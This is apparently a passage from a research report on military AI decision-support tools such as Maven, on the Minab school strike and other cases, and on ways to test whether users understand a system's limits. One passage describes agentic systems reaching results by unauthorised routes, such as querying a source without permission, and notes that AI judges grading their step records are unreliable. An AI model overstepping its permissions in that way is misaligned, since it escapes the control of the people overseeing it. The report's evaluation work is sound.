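Three sources told CNN that before the Minab school strike, officials had, for the sake of "expediency", ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, even though the Pentagon's target-development platform displayed alerts (The New Arab, *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, 2026). If this account is correct, the software worked in this respect and people overrode it.

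Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had also cut roughly 90 per cent of the staff from several teams that work to reduce civilian harm, and Central Command's team shrank from ten people to one. Nobody from these teams reviewed the site, partly because of the cuts and partly because commanders had decided not to involve them in planning. Such reviews were not compulsory but had become routine. It is unclear whether a review would have raised doubts about the school, though the teams' work includes mapping the civilian surroundings of targets.

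#### Reliance on Maven

The officials also told Bloomberg that some Central Command personnel relied too heavily on the AI in the Maven Smart System and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. The officials did not know why the personnel expected this. Palantir says it is "not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that no evidence shows its software was at fault.

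These staff seem to have misunderstood what the software checked. They may have taken the absence of a warning to mean that the file was current, although nothing in the system had checked whether it was. If so, they relied on a check that did not exist, whereas participants in the experiments on automation bias accepted wrong answers.

The Bloomberg and CNN accounts are hard to reconcile, since one describes people waiting for warnings and the other people ignoring them. Both could be true if the alerts appeared on a separate platform earlier in the process, or if different staff saw them. The published reports do not establish whether either happened.

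Speed is another possible link to AI. According to people involved in the review, Maven cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to several minutes. But the urgency came from the administration's demand for an overwhelming attack. Time pressure helps explain why nobody caught the error in February, but it doesn't explain how the error arose, because staff had already left the data uncorrected for years.

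#### Software error

No published evidence shows that an AI model misidentified the school or that Maven processed its data incorrectly. The New York Times reported in March that investigators had examined whether AI or other software was to blame. Sources quoted that month in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blamed people. The site already had the wrong label when it was entered into Maven, which then included it among the recommended targets for the first day. A program that ranked targets perfectly according to the same data would also have recommended it.

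Semafor also argued that reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared old and new satellite images. CNN's later account weakens that defence, because an alert about the age of the intelligence is a reason to compare them.

The case can even support using more software. The Straits Times' *Pentagon sees broader role for AI in setting military targets* reports that some targeting experts favour automated checks of target files against public sources such as Google Maps, with a person reviewing any anomalies. Such a check might find a school that has its own website. After the strike, Palantir added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that it had already caught some anomalies, but gave no figures for missed errors or false alarms.

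#### The UN findings and the unpublished report

In September a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had carried out the strike and that it was a war crime. The school building, not the naval base, was the intended point of impact, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. The mission judged that the United States had acted recklessly by failing to update its intelligence and verify the target. The US State Department rejected the findings, which are not legally binding.

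The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* reports the mission's statement that the United States had relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. Accounts from American officials instead describe an outdated building label. Both could have contributed, but they would require different remedies. A newer satellite image could correct the label, while a false report about a commander would need checking against another source.

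The full Pentagon investigation began in March. Egypt Independent reports that, according to lawmakers, an officer from outside Central Command submitted a first version in April and the command has held it since. In October, officials planned to withhold the report until after the elections at the earliest, according to *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* in The Straits Times. The Pentagon said the investigation was still under way. A House defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the report to the House Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completing it. The conclusions were still unpublished in late November, nine months after the strike. By comparison, the Navy released a censored version of Fogarty's report within seven weeks of the Vincennes incident.

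### A ship and an air strike with little evidence

Homeland Security News Wire gives only one sentence to the Chinese commercial ship that US forces nearly boarded after an AI-assisted assessment. It does not identify the ship or the system, explain what stopped the boarding, or say outright that the assessment was wrong. If the assessment was wrong, the cause could have been a false report, an incorrect match between two sources, or information fabricated by a model. The incident is a reason to ask for an investigation, but there is not yet enough evidence to conclude that any of these errors occurred.

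The evidence is also thin for the American air strike in Iraq in February 2024 that killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, because Central Command could not say whether AI had been involved. Even if Maven did find the target, calling the strike "AI-assisted" would not explain the death. The software could have correctly located a military site, and the death could have resulted from the choice of weapon or a poor estimate of who was nearby.

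### Misread data and wrong classifications

| Case | What the system provided | Was it correct? | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vincennes | Height, speed and transponder code | Yes | Misread the data and fired at a supposed F-14 |
| Tornado | Classification as an anti-radiation missile | No | Accepted it and fired |
| F/A-18 | Classification as a ballistic missile | No | Readied the launchers, and the system fired |
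| Minab | A recommended target with an outdated label | No, because the data was wrong | Approved the target, reportedly after ignoring warnings |
| Chinese ship | An assessment that it carried nuclear components | Apparently not | Nearly boarded it |

The Vincennes and Patriot cases seem to support opposite lessons. Rogers's crew would have done better to trust the data on their screens, while the Patriot crews had learned to trust theirs too much. Training everyone to defer to the display would prevent some accidents like the Vincennes case but cause more like the Patriot cases, and general advice to be sceptical would do the reverse.

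Advice to check a system's output is more useful if it specifies what evidence to check against, because that evidence must not share the original error. On the Vincennes, the system had the right altitude figures, so another look at successive readings would have been enough. The Patriot crew would still have seen a missile if they had looked at their display for longer, so they needed information from outside the battery. At Minab, rereading the target file would only have confirmed the old label, so the reviewer needed a recent image.

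Such lessons may be harder to draw from accidents involving machine-learning systems. Fogarty could reconstruct what Aegis displayed because the ship had recorded it. Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, told a congressional human rights commission that small changes in the input can substantially change a statistical system's output (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Investigators of an accident involving an AI-DSS would therefore need a record of the model version, the data it received and what the user saw. Without a record of what the user saw, they could not tell whether the output was misleading or the user misread it.

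### Why accident reports do not give error rates

A detailed investigation of one accident can show that a type of failure happens, but not how often. The 2003 Tornado case showed that a trained Patriot crew can fail to notice that an aircraft is friendly.

Patriot is unusual because some of the totals needed to calculate a rate of mistaken strikes are public, but the rate depends heavily on which total is used. Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft in about 41,000 flights, or roughly one in 20,000, which is the relevant figure for a pilot who wants to know the risk of a flight. An operator who is about to fire needs to know how many of the targets engaged were friendly. Patriot engaged nine enemy missiles and the two friendly aircraft, so that share was about 18 per cent. Neither figure measures how often the software misclassified aircraft, because the software could have produced many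 false threats that nobody fired at.

Most successes are not investigated. If the Patriot crew had waited a few more seconds and the software had reclassified the Tornado, the aircraft would have landed and there would have been no inquiry. Investigators also seldom examine cases in which a crew correctly accepts the system's warning of a real threat. Accident reports therefore include many cases in which trusting or distrusting the system led to a mistake and few in which the same behaviour worked, which can make both look more dangerous than they are.

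Hindsight also distorts investigations, because investigators know which decision ended badly and look for what preceded it. At Minab they reportedly found ignored warnings, a tight deadline and heavy reliance on Maven. The same headquarters handled about 1,000 other targets struck within the first 24 hours, and some of these conditions presumably applied to many of them. Suppose staff ignored alerts about old intelligence for 300 targets and only one of those files was wrong. The alerts would then have been a poor guide to which files were wrong, and staff might have learned to dismiss them as a result. If staff ignored only three alerts and one of those files was wrong, each alert would have justified stopping the process. Investigators could distinguish these situations by comparing how often each warning sign appeared in mistaken strikes and in similar correct ones.

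## How decision-makers' knowledge of a system can be assessed

Before the strike on the school in Minab, some American personnel reportedly expected the Maven Smart System to flag outdated intelligence, which it apparently did not do. A training question such as "Does the software warn you when a file is old?" could have exposed the mistake. Assessments of what personnel know about a system's capabilities are meant to find such misunderstandings before an operation, including cases where people underestimate the system and ignore good output.

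### General, system-specific and case-specific knowledge

General knowledge of AI includes how a model learns from examples, why it may fail on images unlike those examples, and why a label can be wrong despite a high confidence score. This knowledge applies across systems, and a staff college can teach it to hundreds of officers at once. But an analyst cannot learn from it how often a particular program mislabels flour sacks as ammunition crates.

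That requires knowledge of the system itself. The vision model in the earlier example identified 78 of 80 vehicles by day but only 12 of 20 at night, and a general course on AI could not teach those figures. Users also need to know a system's assumptions. In *Decision Support Systems*, a paper based on German military studies from the 1990s, Tolk and Kunde (2010) argued that training should cover the mathematical methods behind the software so that every user would understand its assumptions and limits.

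A simulation needs exact, complete data to start from, but a headquarters has reports that are vague, incomplete and sometimes contradictory. A person or program must turn these reports into exact positions before the simulation can compare plans. An officer who does not know about this step may assume that a precise forecast is based on precise information.

Finally, the user has to judge whether an output holds in the present case. Suppose the model's night images all came from clear nights, and tonight smoke is drifting over the brickworks. The analyst has to notice the difference, recognise that the test results may no longer apply, and look for evidence from another source. Knowing the test results does not ensure that someone will notice the smoke, and an experienced drone operator may notice at once that a label looks wrong without knowing any of the figures.

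People in a headquarters do not all need the same knowledge of a system. Wood and Rebera (2026) observe in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* that a senior commander might introduce a system with only a generic understanding of it, while a unit's leaders would consider which team members know it best. In the brickworks case, the analyst needs to know the night-time error rate, but the commander needs to know at least that the identification depends on night images and whom to ask about their reliability.

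### What the Political Declaration requires

The *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* makes this need a political commitment. It calls on states to train the people who use military AI, or approve its use, so that they "sufficiently understand the capabilities and limitations of those systems". The training should enable them to make judgements suited to the context and reduce the risk of automation bias.

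The United States developed the declaration, which is not legally binding, and launched it in The Hague in February 2023. By 1 November that year, 32 states had endorsed it, according to a Lieber Institute article of the same title (2023). The US Air Force's 315th Airlift Wing later reported 47 endorsing states, and Kahn and colleagues put the number at nearly 60 by October 2024.

The provision applies to much more than weapons, because the declaration's description of AI includes generating recommendations. It also covers people who approve the use of a system, so a commander cannot rely entirely on analysts to understand it. But the declaration does not define "sufficiently" or propose a way to test people's understanding, although it asks for "appropriate and rigorous testing and assurance" of the technology throughout a system's life. A state could therefore test its software thoroughly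 and train its officers without assessing what they had learned.

### How much understanding is enough

Wood and Rebera argue that before using an opaque system, a person should have at least some understanding of how it functions, what mistakes it might make and how serious they could be. In their view, someone without this understanding ought not to use the system, and someone with only a little should restrict its use, for example to a small area, a short period or cautious settings. Wood and Rebera do not expect a commander to match the developers' technical knowledge.

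They attribute much of this understanding to experience, and compare it to getting to know a new colleague or to the way a skilled handler reads an animal's behaviour. A user learns where the system performs well and which signs suggest it is near its limits.

In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) propose a standard that sounds less demanding. They argue that a commander can delegate to a machine on the basis of "functional confidence", which means relying on what it can do within defined bounds. In their fictional scenario, a soldier is badly wounded and enemy air defences prevent evacuation by air. The commander tells an uncrewed vehicle to take the soldier to a field hospital by a partly covered route and to report any change that would add more than 5 per cent to the journey. A fallen tree forces a 7 per cent detour. The vehicle's message fails to get through,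 so it takes the detour on its own, and the commander approves this afterwards.

The commander in the story does not need to know how the software picks a route, but the vehicle's makers and testers have trained, evaluated and certified it for this kind of mission in the preceding months. Hepworth and colleagues also want commanders to understand a robot's "performance envelope" before giving it a task. Both positions therefore require the user to know a system's limits, and they differ mainly on how much the user must know about likely mistakes within those limits and how much to leave to certification.

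For decision support, Wood and Rebera's standard seems safer. It is easy to see whether the vehicle has succeeded, because the soldier either reaches the hospital or does not. A commander gets no such confirmation from a file that calls the brickworks a "probable ammunition store", and may use the software for months without learning whether confidence in it was justified. The vehicle scenario is also fictional and ends well, so it can illustrate functional confidence but cannot show that such confidence would be enough. Hepworth and colleagues say only that it can "possibly" suffice in the case they describe.

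Wood and Rebera hold that good judgement does not reduce to rules and that many valuable human traits are hard to measure. If they are right, no written test can capture everything that makes a user reliable. Yet they also expect superiors to withhold a system from subordinates who lack the judgement to use it, so superiors must assess that judgement somehow. Testers can help without writing down rules for good judgement, by giving an officer realistic cases and recording which recommendations the officer accepts.

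### Six ways to assess a user

The table applies the main methods to an analyst working on the brickworks.

| Method | Example | How to score it |
|---|---|---|
| Self-rating | "How well do you understand when this software goes wrong?" | The number chosen on a scale |
| Knowledge quiz | "Does the software check the age of its images?" | The share of answers that match the documentation and test results |
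| Explanation | Explain where the label "probable ammunition store" came from | Assessors' marks against a list of essential points |
| Prediction | Say how many of 20 night images the software will mislabel | The distance between the forecast and the actual number |
| Situation-awareness probes | With the exercise paused and the screens dark, say which enemy units are sightings and which are guesses | The share of answers that match the exercise's records |
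| Observed reliance | Decide on a set of files, some with planted errors | Separate rates for following right and wrong recommendations |

Self-ratings are quick and can reveal who feels unprepared, but they cannot show whether that feeling is accurate. An analyst who has never heard of the night-time problem may feel confident. People also tend to rate technology in general rather than the particular system. Kahn and colleagues asked participants to react to seven statements about AI, including one that AI is, on balance, more accurate than humans. Among the public, agreement exceeded disagreement by 26.6 percentage points, while among the cadets, disagreement exceeded agreement by 6.9 points. The cadets' caution sounds sensible, but it is about AI in general rather than any particular task.

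Asking decision-makers to explain a system's output can expose false beliefs that a multiple-choice question would miss. For example, an analyst might give the right label and error rate but add that two independent sources support the identification, when both come from the same mistranslated call. Assessors should ask where the data came from, what the software did with it and what nobody checked. They cannot fairly expect decision-makers to explain a model's inner workings when its developers cannot. The method favours fluent speakers. Assessors may also disagree about how complete an answer is, so at least two should mark it separately.

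Written explanations are now weaker evidence that a decision-maker understands a system. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) warn in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* that AI tools can now produce documents that look coherent without any human understanding behind them. An officer could submit a polished account of a target-nomination system yet be unable to answer questions about it. Oral questioning without access to AI tools makes this lack of understanding harder to hide.

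Predictions test whether a user can apply knowledge to new cases. An analyst who knows only that the vision model is right 90 per cent of the time would expect two errors in 20 night images. One who knows the breakdown would expect eight. Testers can also ask for a probability for each image and compute the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and what happened, where 1 means the label was right and 0 means it was wrong:

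Brier score = average of (stated probability − outcome)²

Lower scores are better. Over the 100 test images, an analyst who always gives the system's label a 90 per cent chance of being correct would score 0.09. An analyst who says 97.5 per cent for daylight images and 60 per cent for night images would score 0.0675. Both are right about the system's average accuracy, but the second has a better idea of which labels to doubt. The score does not measure whether the analyst would act on that doubt with a superior waiting for an answer, and calculating it requires test cases with known answers.

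Situation-awareness probes measure what people have noticed while working. In an exercise using the South Korean planning design, with its solid and dashed map symbols, organisers could pause the work, hide the map and ask staff which guns were inferred, how old the latest image was and what the software would probably recommend next. These questions test what the staff have seen, how they interpret it and what they expect to happen.

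Such probes identify users who once learned the symbols but no longer pay attention to them. Their timing matters because a pause gives the staff a break they would not get in war, and the staff can learn from early questions what to watch for later. Hepworth and colleagues add that questionnaires and scales work poorly when the displayed information and the questions worth asking keep changing. An officer can also describe the situation perfectly and still accept a wrong recommendation.

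Observing when users rely on a system comes closest to showing what armed forces want to know, because the user has to make a decision. However, a correct decision can come from luck, habit or general suspicion. A user who rejects a false file may have spotted an old image in it, or may have rejected every third file that day. A short interview afterwards about the reason for each decision helps to distinguish knowledge from chance.

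### What the cadets' quiz measured

The West Point study shows how a knowledge quiz can fail to test the knowledge that matters. Kahn and colleagues asked participants two questions about AI. One asked them to select every correct statement from a list that included "Machine learning is a type of artificial intelligence". The other asked what types of AI there are. The intended answer was evidently "Supervised, Unsupervised and Reinforcement Learning", which are three ways of training a model.

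Of the 236 cadets, 33 (14 per cent) answered both questions correctly. In the earlier survey of nine countries, only 25 of 9,000 people (0.3 per cent) did. The cadets' success rate was about 50 times as high, but this does not show how much West Point had taught them, because the public had answered three years earlier and included people of all ages and levels of education. The gap was much smaller on the partial scores, which also count those who got only some of the answers right. The cadets averaged 0.53 out of 1, compared with 0.27 for members of the public of similar age and education.

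The question about types of AI is also open to dispute. Supervised, unsupervised and reinforcement learning are all branches of machine learning, and they don't cover older forms of AI such as the handwritten rules in CADET. A specialist could reasonably have chosen "None of the above" and been marked wrong.

Kahn and colleagues included the quiz score in their AI background index. In 870 easier rounds from both groups in which the AI adviser was wrong, the index did not significantly predict who would follow the advice. The estimated effect was 0.069 (standard error 0.116), which is consistent with no effect or a modest effect in either direction.

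The result does not show that knowledge is useless. The quiz made up only a third of the index, and the published analysis does not test it separately. The model also includes a term for being a cadet, which would absorb any benefit of knowledge that the cadets shared. Most importantly, neither quiz question was about the adviser in the aircraft task, and because that adviser's errors were random, even an expert in machine learning would have known no more about it than anyone else.

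A more useful quiz for an AI-DSS would ask about the system in front of the user:

- Under which conditions has anyone tested it, and how often was it wrong in each?
- Which sources does it use, and what does the screen show when one of them drops out?
- Does it check the age of a file, or only display the date?
- Which of its outputs are observations, and which are inferences?

The possible answers should include "Nobody has tested that", because a user who invents an error rate for the system in smoke is more dangerous than one who admits that none exists. The scoring should also reflect the harm each mistake could cause. An officer who wrongly believes that the software rejects outdated files should not pass, even with nine of ten answers correct.

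### Scoring reliance with planted errors

A person's overall accuracy can conceal a serious weakness in how they use advice. In a hypothetical test, a system makes 100 yes-or-no recommendations about whether a building is a military store, and 80 are right. One user follows 76 of the right recommendations and 12 of the 20 wrong ones. Rejecting a wrong yes-or-no recommendation produces the right answer, so the user makes 84 correct decisions (76 + 8) despite following most of the wrong recommendations.

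| | Right recommendations followed (of 80) | Wrong recommendations followed (of 20) | Correct decisions (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting everything | 80 | 20 | 80 |
| The user | 76 | 12 | 84 |
| A more sceptical user | 64 | 0 | 84 |

Reporting only the overall score would hide how differently the two users respond to the system's advice. Both score 84 per cent, compared with the system's 80 per cent. The first user follows 60 per cent of the system's incorrect recommendations. The second, who is more sceptical, follows none of them but also rejects 16 correct recommendations.

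A commander's preference between the two users should depend on the consequences of their mistakes. If all 20 wrong recommendations label a civilian building as a military store, the first user accepts 12 false targets. The sceptic accepts none, but the 16 correct recommendations the sceptic rejects may include real ammunition stores whose shells will later hit the bridges. Assessors should therefore also report false "yes" and false "no" answers separately.

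The first user shows some ability to tell good advice from bad, which further training could build on. That user accepted 88 recommendations and scored 84 per cent. Someone who accepted 88 without looking at the evidence would follow about 70 of the right ones and reject about 2 of the wrong ones, for a score of roughly 73 per cent.

Even so, 84 per cent might be a poor result. If the same person, or a similar one, scores 90 per cent on such cases without the software, the advice is making decisions worse. A proper test needs to compare scores with and without the software, using different cases of equal difficulty so that nobody can answer from memory.

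The test also needs to include enough wrong recommendations. If a user follows 12 out of 20, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true rate at which they follow wrong recommendations runs from about 39 to 78 per cent. A pass mark of 50 per cent could not reliably separate this user from one who deserves to pass. If the system were right 95 per cent of the time, 100 ordinary cases would contain only about five wrong recommendations, so testers would have to add more.

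The planted errors should resemble the system's real ones, and the user must have a way to find them. If testers change the label on a school but leave a recent satellite image in the file, the user can catch the mistake by looking at the image. If every document repeats the false label, even a well-informed user can only guess. Testers might plant half the errors where the system is known to be weak, such as in night images, and half where it usually does well. A user who catches mainly the errors in night images is probably using knowledge of the system, while one who catches both kinds equally may be relying on careful inspection.

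The time of the test matters too. Wood and Rebera treat judgement as a limited resource that fatigue, overload and emotional stress deplete. A score from a rested officer at a desk may overstate how well the same officer would judge at the end of a night shift. Testers could present one set of files at the start of an exercise and a matching set 12 hours later, then compare how many wrong recommendations the officer follows in each.

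### The Personal Understanding Statement

Barrett and colleagues propose a way to combine several of these methods in one record. Their proposal is for decisions about whether to train or deploy frontier AI systems (the most advanced general-purpose models), not for combat. The person responsible for a training or deployment decision would write a Personal Understanding Statement, claiming that they understand enough to make the decision and giving evidence for that claim. Other people could challenge the statement, and its author could revise it.

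The statement covers four things that the decision-maker has to understand:

- the argument and evidence that the system is safe to deploy
- the system and the surroundings in which it will operate
- the decision and what the decision-maker will be accountable for
- the way the decision has been framed, and why that framing was chosen

For each of these, the decision-maker must show that they can explain, reason, predict, challenge and revise, which makes 20 combinations to test. The methods above include explanation and prediction. Challenging means finding weaknesses in the case for the system, and revising means changing one's view when new evidence calls for it. An officer could show both by naming the evidence that would disprove the label "ammunition store" and then responding to a new image of children in the yard.

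The decision-maker also has to record what they do not understand and whether it matters. This is more useful than rating their own understanding out of five, because someone else can examine the particular gaps they list. For example, a commander who reads "I do not know whether the software has seen smoke before" knows what to find out.

The statement draws on a second document, the Understanding Basis, which explains why the available account of the system is good enough. It also identifies simplifications that are false in detail but true enough for the decision. For example, "The model is right nine times in ten" may be true enough for deciding how many analysts to hire, but it is not true enough for deciding whether to believe a label on a night image.

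Barrett and colleagues tried the method on a fictional robotics company that wants an AI agent to write code for robots working beside people. They also applied it to the argument of Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, where the uncertainty and the stakes are far greater. They were able to write such statements and devise tests for all four subjects and all five abilities. Nobody has taken the tests, so it is not yet known whether the answers distinguish people who understand a system from those who do not.

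The most useful idea for armed forces may be the distinction between what a system's documentation contains and what the responsible person has understood of it. Extensive test results are weak evidence that the commander who signs the approval understands the system. Officers with only minutes to decide could not prepare a full statement for every strike, but a headquarters could prepare most of it once for each system and type of task, leaving the officer to judge only what is different about the case at hand. Barrett and colleagues also expect that understanding of complex, high-stakes systems will be spread across people and documents. In a targeting cell, the analyst may know the error rate, the lawyer the legal limits and the commander the purpose of the strike. An assessor who tested each of them separately would not learn whether the analyst's doubts reach the commander.

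### Official tests and user qualifications

Department of Defense Manual 5000.101, issued in 2024, is the Pentagon's manual for the operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. Its definition of AI, which Hepworth and colleagues reproduce, covers machines that make "predictions, recommendations, or decisions", and so includes decision support software. Operational tests put equipment in the hands of typical users under realistic conditions, so they are well suited to human-systems testing, which examines how people and equipment perform together. Testers could include planted errors and situation-awareness probes.

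Such a test serves a different purpose from a user qualification. If 30 analysts try a new version of the software and follow 20 per cent of its errors on average, the military learns something about the software, its display and the training that came with it. But six of the analysts may have followed nearly all of the errors and the other 24 almost none. The average also provides no information about an officer who joins the headquarters a year later. Qualifying that officer requires an individual test result and a pass mark.

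The published figures for Maven count users or licences. They do not show how many users have passed a test on what its models can and cannot do, or whether those who approve targets must meet a higher standard than those who only look at the map. To meet the aim of the Political Declaration, a qualification would have to specify the task and the version of the system. It would also need separate pass marks for accepting good recommendations and rejecting bad ones, because the user who scored 84 per cent overall would otherwise qualify despite following most of the system's errors.

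## Why that knowledge is hard to assess for decision support systems

An army can measure how far a gun shoots by firing it on a test range and recording the distances in a table. An instructor can then ask a gunner how far a shell flies at a given elevation and check the answer against the table. Wind and barrel wear change the distance, but the table can include corrections for both.

The value of an AI-DSS recommendation is much harder to tabulate, because it depends on the question, the data the software received, the enemy and the person reading it. The same program may be right about trucks on a road and wrong about trucks under trees, and it may mislead an officer who mistakes its guesses for sightings. Assessors have to find out how a system performs before they can test what users know about it.

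### Software that changes after the test

Knowledge of a system's error rate goes out of date when the system changes, and the Pentagon wants to make changes faster. Under a strategy memo described in Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), the department's digital and AI office must work with suppliers so that the latest models can enter service within 30 days of public release. Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD’s AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026) contrasts this with the 18 months Microsoft took to bring GPT-4 to the government's top-secret cloud. The 30-day limit is a goal, not evidence that any headquarters has received a model that quickly. In the same memo, the Department of War (2026) orders the services to keep current catalogues of their data and how to access it, which should also make it easier to connect new sources.

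Suppose an analyst learns in spring that a vision model mislabels 8 of 20 night images. A summer update cuts this to 3 but makes the model confuse cement mixers with rocket launchers. On a quiz written in spring, the analyst would still get credit for the outdated answer.

Some systems also change without an update. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase et al., 2026) examines agentic systems, which pursue a goal through many steps and choose sources and tools along the way. In one of its invented scenarios, a system maintains a naval task group's picture of the situation from one watch to the next. The relieving officer inherits the system's earlier inferences along with its observations, and the display does not separate the two. The system's memory now influences its behaviour in ways that testers never saw, but the version number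 is the same, so nothing prompts a new test.

### Late or missing ground truth

An operator can check the label "tank" by looking at the image. In *Fighting with Data*, a US Army War College monograph, Pfaff (2026) contrasts this with plans and assessments of enemy intent, which nobody can verify in advance and people may still dispute afterwards.

Decision support software might predict that the enemy will attack a bridge within two days. If the brigade reinforces the bridge and no attack comes, the forecast may have been wrong, or the reinforcements may have deterred the enemy. An assessor therefore cannot tell from the outcome whether the commander was right to believe the software.

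Facts about the past can also arrive too late to be useful. Months after the school strike in Minab, the Pentagon had still not published its findings, so other users of the same targeting software could not learn from them which of their assumptions had been wrong.

Headquarters also get more feedback on the strikes they approve than on those they refuse. If an officer approves a strike on the brickworks, analysts will study the ruins, and secondary explosions may confirm that it held ammunition. If the officer refuses, probably nobody will ever find out whether it did. A headquarters that learns only from its strikes will therefore know more about the false nominations it accepted than about the correct ones it rejected.

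### Plans without a right answer

Suppose a brigade will cross a river once and has two plans, one with a 70 per cent chance of success and the other with 60 per cent. Telling the plans apart by results alone would take about 350 crossings with each, at the usual 5 per cent significance level and 80 per cent power.

The tool that Park and colleagues propose would recommend a plan that is "optimal" only by the criteria its designers chose. Assessors who want a more independent standard have to ask experts, or another AI system, to judge the plans, and that standard then depends on how the judges work.

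Epstein (2026), in *Thumb on the scale*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, measured this effect in a computer-run exercise. In nine games, scripted players proposed 378 actions and stated the odds of success. An adjudicator turned the odds into a target number, and a 20-sided die decided whether the action succeeded. Epstein kept the die rolls fixed and changed only how the adjudicator set the target:

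- Under the rigid method, a rulebook set it.
- Under the semi-rigid method, an AI judge could adjust the rulebook's number.
- Under the free method, the judge set the number alone.

Epstein then reran the same judges on the same actions, and 3 to 6 per cent of outcomes changed under the semi-rigid method and 14 to 16 per cent under the free one. Replacing one AI model with another added only about 3 percentage points, a difference too small to confirm with nine games.

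The total score hid many of the changes. A panel of four judges reversed 40 of the rulebook's 378 outcomes, but the number of successes changed by only 8 because 24 reversals went one way and 16 the other.

The experiment measured how stable the rulings were, not whether they were correct, and Epstein has not yet shown that the result holds for grading written work. If it does, officers' test scores could be seriously unreliable. Suppose an officer judges 100 machine-written plans, and an examiner who marks the answers twice changes the verdict on 15 of them. The officer's score could then move by up to 15 points even though the answers stayed the same. A fixed scoring rule would make the score steadier, but a poor rule would produce the same wrong mark every time.

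### Open-ended work by language models

When a language model summarises intelligence reports, it is unclear what counts as one error. Suppose every summary has 30 sentences and half of the summaries contain one false sentence. The error rate is then under 2 per cent if counted by sentence and 50 per cent if counted by summary. Neither figure includes omissions, such as a report about refugees that the model left out.

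Errors that look alike can also differ greatly in importance. Richard and colleagues imagine a system that proposes two unit reassignments. One moves a maintenance unit between support areas. The other removes the unit screening the main attack an hour before the attack begins. A tester who sorts outputs by type would put both under "unit reassignment" and might examine only the first.

Agentic systems are even harder to assess because they can reach an acceptable answer by an unacceptable route, such as querying a source without permission. Testers therefore have to examine the steps as well as the result. Language models can help grade the long records of these steps, but Richard and colleagues cite research in which none of the AI judges tested performed well on every type of task. Rewording the grading instructions without changing their meaning also changed verdicts. In another study,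 changing the written reasoning but not the actions raised the judges' false-positive rate by up to 90 per cent. Richard and colleagues conclude that such judges suit exploration and triage better than certification.

### Enemies who adapt

Makers of self-driving cars can list the roads, speeds and weather a car is designed for, then test it in a sample of those conditions. Richard and colleagues doubt that this method will transfer easily to war, where an opponent tries to create conditions that are not on the list.

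Suppose software finds 45 of 50 known ammunition stores in spring, mainly from fresh wheel tracks. The enemy notices which stores get hit and starts sweeping the tracks away. By summer the unchanged software finds only 20 of 50. An analyst who still expects it to find 90 per cent is relying on a figure that was correct before the enemy adapted. The software gives no alert for the 30 stores it misses, so the decline may go unnoticed for weeks.

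An enemy can also influence the test. If a force scores its software on the stores it later discovers, and the enemy leaves a few badly hidden ones as decoys, the software's measured success rate will rise while its actual success rate falls.

### Secrecy

Users of a system most need to know the conditions in which it fails, which is also the information an enemy would most like to have. For example, analysts who know that a model cannot recognise vehicles in smoke can ask for a second source when smoke is present, but an enemy who knows this can light fires to hide its vehicles. Armed forces therefore have a sound reason to restrict test results, but the restriction can also keep the results from the people who use the software.

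Outside researchers cannot reliably assess this knowledge. They could ask American analysts how often Maven's current models make mistakes, but they could not check the answers because the models' recognition rates are unpublished.

Commercial secrecy has a similar effect. *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (Browne and Bailey, 2025) calls for contracts that secure data rights, so that the military is not left with a model it cannot inspect or update. In a coalition, an officer may also receive an assessment from an ally's software but be barred by classification rules from seeing the software's test results.

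### Knowledge spread over a staff

An analyst's 2019 note about changes at the Minab site was reportedly not in the main targeting database. The organisation had the relevant knowledge, but the people who approved the strike apparently did not. The analyst would have scored well if tested in 2019, and the approving officers might also have scored well if tested on how Maven worked.

Pfaff argues that knowledge in a headquarters arises from people, software, displays and procedures working together, so no one person holds all of it. This makes it harder to decide what a commander should be expected to know. If the law holds commanders responsible for everything they should have known, he writes, they may avoid systems they cannot fully understand. If it holds them responsible only for what they could have known, opaque software may become an excuse for human failures.

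Software can also remove the conversations in which a staff used to discover its mistakes. In another of Richard and colleagues' scenarios, separate AI agents plan supplies, strikes and intelligence collection, and a coordinating program combines the results. The supply plan might assume that a bridge stays open while the strike plan destroys it, even though each plan is sound by itself. A supply officer and an artillery officer would probably have found the conflict by talking to each other. Testing either officer's knowledge would not reveal that they no longer have that conversation.

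### How many wrong recommendations a test needs

Even with known answers and unchanging software, a test needs many cases. Suppose an army wants to show that an analyst follows fewer than 5 per cent of a system's wrong recommendations. If the analyst's true rate is q, the chance of catching every error in a test with n wrong recommendations is:

chance of a perfect score = (1 − q)ⁿ

If q is 5 per cent, an analyst's chance of catching every wrong recommendation first drops below 5 per cent when there are 59 of them. An analyst who catches all 59, or about 60, therefore gives the army 95 per cent confidence that q is below 5 per cent.

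In ordinary work, wrong recommendations are mixed with right ones, so the number of files an analyst must review to see 59 wrong recommendations depends on how often the system errs.

| System's error rate | Ordinary files needed, on average | Time at three minutes a file |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 295 | 15 hours |
| 5% | 1,180 | 59 hours |
| 1% | 5,900 | 295 hours |

The fewer mistakes a system makes, the longer it takes to find out whether a user would catch them. This is a problem if AI can be most dangerous when it is most reliable, as Zerilli and colleagues argue in a book that Pfaff cites.

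Requiring a perfect score is also harsh. An analyst who follows 2 per cent of wrong recommendations meets the army's standard but has only a 30 per cent chance of catching all 59. Allowing one mistake would be fairer, but the test would then need 93 wrong recommendations, or 1,860 ordinary files at a 5 per cent error rate.

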